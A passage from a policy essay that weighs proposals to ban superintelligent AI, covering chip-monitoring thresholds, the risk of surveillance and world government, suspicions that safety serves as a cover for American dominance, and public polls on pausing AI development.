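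Critics think he underrates that risk. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments have usually softened or fallen partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries abroad. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with. Caplan put the chance of a totalitarian world state that lasts a thousand years at about 5%, though this is as much a guess as estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a single world government could ruin civilisation with one bad decision, whereas separate governments limit the damage from one another's mistakes.

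Another objection is that no technology has yet destroyed civilisation. Someone can always say that the next one will, and a government could use that argument to justify watching everyone forever. Bostrom answers that waiting for proof is no use if we would be dead by the time we had it. That is true, but it is equally true of every imagined invention, so the case for monitoring has to rest on evidence about a particular technology.

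### How many computers would someone have to watch?

For AI today, the monitoring could be fairly narrow, because the chips that matter cost tens of thousands of dollars each and sit mostly in data centres. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on how the Pentagon should prepare for AGI, warns that what AGI needs is already present in "dozens of facilities around the world" and, unlike uranium enrichment, leaves no radiological signature. For people worried about surveillance, the small number of sites is almost comforting, since governments can inspect dozens of buildings without making anyone wear a camera.

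The trouble comes later, as better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous training run needs. Suppose, for illustration, that such a run needs 10,000 frontier chips today and that this number falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long it would take for a smaller cluster to be enough, and the largest number of such clusters that the world's current 20.2 million frontier chips could make up.

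| Chips needed for a dangerous run | Years from now | Most clusters of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | About 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | About 20,000 |
| 100 | 4.2 | About 200,000 |
| 16 | 5.9 | About 1.3 million |
| 1 | 8.4 | About 20 million |

The real number of clusters would be much lower at first, because companies keep most of their chips together. But the world will have more and better chips in eight years. The MIRI draft would monitor anything above 16 chips from the start, so on these assumptions dangerous work would fit under its limit after about six years. Inspectors would then have to enter small offices and eventually homes. AI would have changed from a danger that calls for agreements between states into something like Bostrom's easy nukes.

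The drafters want to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods. That may work, but it means monitoring ideas instead of computers. The United States has tried something similar with nuclear weapons. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about them as secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. AI methods would probably be harder to keep secret, since far more people understand the field and many of them publish research as part of their job.

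Supporters can answer that the ban would end once researchers knew how to control superintelligence, and that a company or government with an obedient superintelligence could impose a more complete tyranny than any chip inspector could. Both are strong replies, but they make the length of the ban crucial, and nobody knows how to set it. A monitoring system for large clusters that expires unless governments renew it seems acceptable for the sake of safety. An open-ended system that extends to personal computers as the technology spreads to them is much harder to defend, and MIRI's critics are right to ask what would stop the first from becoming the second.

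### Safety as a cover for dominance

Hu did not believe that the United States would bomb data centres to protect humanity. He wrote that military force was the last option of a country losing its technological lead, and listed recent American pressure on Venezuela and Panama as signs of what it would do to stay dominant. Some online readers in the West were suspicious because they thought warnings about AGI existed mainly to keep money flowing into AI companies.

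Hu could quote many American strategists in support. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put spending on computing by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion this year, and write that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". CNAS recommends talking to China and, in the same list, denying it American technology. If a government with these views declared a Chinese project too dangerous to continue, Chinese officials would naturally ask why it considered only the Chinese project dangerous.

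Stokes, though, is open about studying competition, which is in his title, so "pretext" isn't quite the right word for him. Loss of control is only one of the five ways he thinks AGI could change the balance of power. The charge is more accurate as a warning about what a government might do with MIRI's arguments than as a description of what MIRI wants.

MIRI and Yudkowsky can reply that their ban would stop American companies first, since those companies are ahead. That answers most of the charge, but a freeze on training would still let people use existing models, so the country with the best models and the most chips would keep its advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused resentment for half a century by letting five countries keep their bombs while the rest promised not to build any. A treaty on AI would be more convincing if the leading countries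 shared the benefits of their existing models with the countries they were asking to stop.

In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether China and other foreign powers were stirring up opposition to American data centres. The Chinese state newspaper 科技日报 replied in *正听丨美国民众反对数据中心建设，这也怪中国？* (2026) that Americans had their own reasons, such as electricity bills. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but it cites an analyst at Graphika, an American company that tracks online influence campaigns, who found no evidence of a large foreign operation.

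### What do the polls say?

According to 科技日报, a Gallup poll of May 2026 found that 70% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Local opposition had cancelled or delayed 75 projects in the first three months of the year. These objections are about noise, power and water as much as AI, and someone who opposes a nearby data centre may have no view on superintelligence.

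Several polls have asked about stopping or slowing AI itself:

| Poll | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, United States, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some AI development | 69% |
| Sentience Institute, United States, 2023 | A ban on AI smarter than humans | 63% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, early 2025 | A law against smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% |

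The results are very similar, even though AI changed a lot between 2023 and 2025. Campaign groups commissioned the last two polls, and many respondents had probably thought little about the subject. Even so, the public seems much closer to Yudkowsky's aim than one would guess from the laughter at the White House.

None of these four questions asked about using force, so they can't show whether people would support it. Respondents could agree that nobody should build superintelligence without considering what it would take to enforce a ban. A useful poll would ask separately about inspectors in American data centres, a trade war with a country that refused to join, an airstrike on a weak country, and an airstrike on one with nuclear weapons. Support would probably fall at each step.

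The closest evidence is a CNN poll taken after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It found that 56% of Americans disapproved of the strikes, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate and Americans had been hearing about the danger of an Iranian bomb for more than twenty years.
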